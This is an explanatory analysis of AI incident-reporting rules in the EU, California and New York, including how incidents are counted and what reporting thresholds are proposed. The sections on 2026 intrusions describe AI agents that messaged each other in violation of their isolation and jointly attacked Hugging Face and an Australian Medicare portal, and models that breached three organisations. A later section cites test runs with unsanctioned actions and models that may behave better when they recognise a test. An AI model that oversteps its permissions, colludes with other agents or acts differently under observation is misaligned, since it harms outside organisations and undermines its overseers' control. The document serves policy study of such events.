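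The main terms are below. The deadlines for general-purpose models come from the code of practice.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is harm needed? | Yes, except perhaps for breaches of fundamental rights | Same definition, but unclear for cybersecurity breaches | Yes, except for deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Same as California |
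| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives reports? | National authorities or the AI Office | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for imminent risks | An office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for imminent risks |
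| What must be published? | Nothing under Article 73 | Nothing under Article 55 | No individual reports; anonymised yearly summary for the legislature and governor from 2027 | Same, from 2028 |
| Status in October 2026 | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply | In force since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California and New York can both fine large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) for failing to report. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

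### What the yearly summaries will leave out

Both states exempt individual incident reports from their public-records laws, so outsiders will depend mostly on the yearly summaries, which can include only what the state collects. Both laws require the reporting form to ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. They don't require the form to ask when the developer found out, so researchers may be unable to measure delays as Everhart and colleagues did for medical devices. They also don't require any measure of exposure, such as how many times the developer ran the model.

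New York's new office can make rules, so it could ask for more. The European Commission's reporting template already asks for the date of detection as well as the start and end dates, but Sidhu and colleagues note that it doesn't define them. The "end" of an incident could be when the developer fixed the system or when the harm stopped, and those might be months apart.

California's count of reported incidents could also fall to zero, even if the number of incidents stayed the same, if the state accepted a federal reporting rule in place of its own. California and New York may each allow developers to comply by following an equivalent federal rule. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, but California's law has no such requirement.

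Even without a federal rule, a count of zero incidents in California's first summary would be weak evidence about how often AI agents escape their restrictions, because most escapes would not meet the reporting threshold.

### The 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages with one another and about 700 had joined the attack.

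At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during faulty evaluations. Code from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The table applies each law's wording to the two disclosures. It assumes that the events disclosed killed or injured nobody. The OpenAI dates come from the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage.

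| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11 to 13 July 2026 | From April 2026 |
| When the developer found out | 20 July | By 30 July |
| When the public found out | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August | 30 July |
| EU: high-risk systems | No, unless the agents were part of a high-risk product on the EU market | Same |
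| EU: general-purpose models | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Same |
| California | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI and showed an increased catastrophic risk | Only if the models deceived Anthropic and showed the same |
| New York | Same test as California, but the law was not yet in force | Same |

Under California's deception trigger, the Hugging Face case depends partly on whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just acted unobserved. The exclusion for evaluations probably wouldn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of its own staff. Someone would then have to judge whether the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The fact that hundreds of agents together attacked a real company is a good argument that it did, but OpenAI could reply that the agents were nowhere near causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

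If the event did qualify, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by 4 August. Under New York's rule, the deadline would have been 23 July, or earlier if OpenAI already had enough evidence for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The public would not have seen either report, because both states keep them confidential.

OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Unauthorised access alone is not a death or an injury, so again only the deception trigger could make it reportable in California. Exposing patients' records in an EU country might count as a breach of fundamental rights, but Article 73 provides for reports to the member states where an incident occurred, and Australia is not in the EU.

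Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. This also complicates a common argument for these laws, made by Gomez and colleagues, that for most types of AI incident developers are almost the only ones who can see a danger before it causes harm. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked, while OpenAI had the records of what its agents had done. A system that took reports only from developers would have missed the event for those four days, and might have missed it altogether if Hugging Face had not noticed. California and New York accept reports from the public, but their officials only have to review those from developers.

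### A count for April to June

At the end of June 2026, a public count of intrusions by Anthropic's models during April, May and June would have included none of the three organisations, because the company did not disclose the breaches until July. By October, a count for the same three months would include at least one of them, and all three if every breach happened before July. The count would have risen even though the controls in place during those months were the same.

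The most recent quarter will therefore tend to look safer than it was. A fairer comparison would count each quarter's incidents after the same delay, for example by comparing the April-to-June incidents known by mid-October with the January-to-March incidents known by mid-July. This requires keeping old versions of the list, and it still fails if companies become quicker or slower to disclose. The earliest of Anthropic's breaches became public at least about three months after it happened. If the company disclosed future breaches within a week, its count after any fixed delay could rise even if its models broke into fewer organisations.

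The number of incidents also depends on what is treated as one event. The breaches Anthropic disclosed could be one incident if a regulator groups them by their common setting, three if it counts organisations, or at least 15 if it counts affected systems. The Hugging Face intrusion could be counted as one attack or as 700 agents breaking the rules.

### Ten unsanctioned actions in 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8%. Because the number of runs is known, this figure is a rate, unlike the number of organisations that Anthropic's models breached.

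If the runs were independent, the true rate under the test conditions was probably between about 4% and 14%. But repeated runs of the same task may turn out the same way. If every four runs counted as only one independent result, the range would be about 3% to 23%. Testers can also define an unsanctioned action before they start and check every run against that definition, so the result doesn't have to depend on someone volunteering a report.

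The institute ran the tests with some safeguards off, so the 8% doesn't measure how often deployed systems take unsanctioned actions. Turning safeguards off is a sensible way to find out what a model might do if they failed, but it doesn't show how well they work. With those safeguards on, the rate on the same tasks would have been about 0.8% if they stopped nine in ten of the unsanctioned actions, or about 7% if they stopped only one in ten.

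Test tasks may also differ from ordinary use. An agent with network access has more opportunities to do something forbidden than a chatbot asked for a recipe. But a model might behave better in a test than in real use if it can recognise the test. Converting 8% of test runs into a number of incidents among customers requires knowing how often customers give models similar tasks and access.

The institute could measure the effect of the missing safeguards by repeating the same tasks with them switched on. Another 122 runs might be enough. If the safeguards cut the rate of unsanctioned actions to 0.8%, testers would expect about one in those runs. If the safeguards had no effect, a difference as large as 10 actions without them and one with them would occur only about 1% of the time. This test would give much better evidence about the safeguards than any number of reported incidents, although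 the results would apply only to the tasks tested.

### Proposals for better thresholds

Gomez and colleagues propose reporting some AI events before anyone is harmed. They take the idea from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox or SARS. Their list has three triggers: help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and the loss of the developer's control over a model.

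The Hugging Face intrusion would probably qualify as a loss of control, although that phrase also needs a definition. A narrower trigger would be easier to apply. If developers had to report whenever one of their AI systems entered another organisation's computers without permission, the rule would cover the incidents involving Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and Anthropic's three organisations. Nobody would have to prove that the model was deceptive or estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

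Gomez and colleagues' framework also includes near misses. One of their cases is an exposed database at Moltbook, a site for AI agents. Security researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens from it in less than three minutes. The harm was modest, but criminals could have done far more with the same access. Under a rule that requires harm, the exposure would become reportable only after someone exploited it.

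A third proposal is to pool related events that are too small to report individually. EU rules already require banks and other financial companies to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause. They also set several measurable thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and losses above €100,000. Pooling would have covered Grok's sexualised images, any one of which might look minor to a regulator.

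Gomez and colleagues tested their framework on ten incidents. It classed five as serious enough for international escalation and two as deserving an alert, and it discarded the other three. The test is useful for finding gaps in a definition, but it can't show how many false alarms the framework would cause, because the researchers chose the cases to cover serious risks and included no sample of routine failures.

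Some of the results also depended on judgement. The framework escalates cases like the Grok images and the psychological harm from chatbots only if their severity is at least 4 on a five-point scale. When the researchers applied their numerical descriptions, neither case reached 4 in any single category of harm, but the researchers classed both as escalations after pooling the events. That may be right, but another team using the same rules could have decided differently.

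Pooling still requires separate events to combine, so it suits a burst of fake images better than continuous harm, such as conversations that gradually make some users' mental illness worse. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show signs of serious mental distress. If every conversation showing these signs triggered a report, reporting would be constant. They suggest agreeing on a normal rate and requiring a report when the rate rises above it.

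This resembles the EU's rule on expected side-effects of medical devices, and it has the same weakness if the company sets the expected rate. The rate could also rise because a company improved its software for recognising distress. Regulators would need to agree on the definition first. Developers would have to run the old and new versions of their detection software on the same conversations whenever they changed it.

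The last proposal is to protect people who report. California already bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee every month on their response. But this protection applies only to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks. An engineer on another team who notices that an agent has entered an outside network might have to rely on more general whistleblower law. Aviation's schemes go further by protecting people who report their own honest mistakes. An AI equivalent would let someone who misconfigured an evaluation report it without fear of being sacked.

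### Burden, secrecy and the incentive not to look

Wider reporting could produce more reports than anyone can read. A developer that ran a million agent tasks a day and found an unsanctioned action in one in every 10,000 would have 100 reports to write each day. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge the burden on both companies and authorities, particularly if people must review each report. Developers could reduce this burden by reporting serious events individually and sending a quarterly total for minor ones that have the same cause, as the FDA allows for some device malfunctions. They would have to publish both the total and the number of tasks, or the public couldn't calculate how often minor events happen, which is the reason to count them.

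The case for secrecy is stronger when a report describes how an attack worked. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from disclosure partly because publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response. Even anonymised totals might identify a company, since few developers train models large enough for the law to cover. But these are better reasons for withholding technical details than for withholding every date, outcome and number of runs, which a state could publish after the developer has fixed the problem.

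Over-reporting is also a risk. If the penalty for failing to report is much worse than the inconvenience of reporting, lawyers may tell developers to report everything that might qualify, and officials could miss a serious warning among thousands of harmless ones. A developer that monitors its models carefully may also file more reports and damage its reputation by doing so. These risks are good reasons to define reporting triggers precisely, but not to limit reporting to incidents in which someone has died.

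The most serious objection is that a duty to report can discourage people from looking, much as the FAA's limits on errors encouraged supervisors to leave some out. A developer that never examines its old test records will not "discover" the incidents in them. New York's standard of reasonable belief helps when staff already have the facts, but does little if nobody has collected them. Automatic monitoring will also miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That study covered operational failures of all kinds, so the share for safety incidents could be very different.

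Regulators could make it less advantageous for developers to miss incidents by requiring them to state how many runs they monitored and how, and by having independent reviewers check a random sample. Suppose a developer reports 20 unauthorised intrusions in a million runs, and reviewers find five in a sample of 10,000. The estimated total would be about 500. If the runs were independent, the range would be roughly 160 to 1,170, so even the low end would be eight times the number reported.
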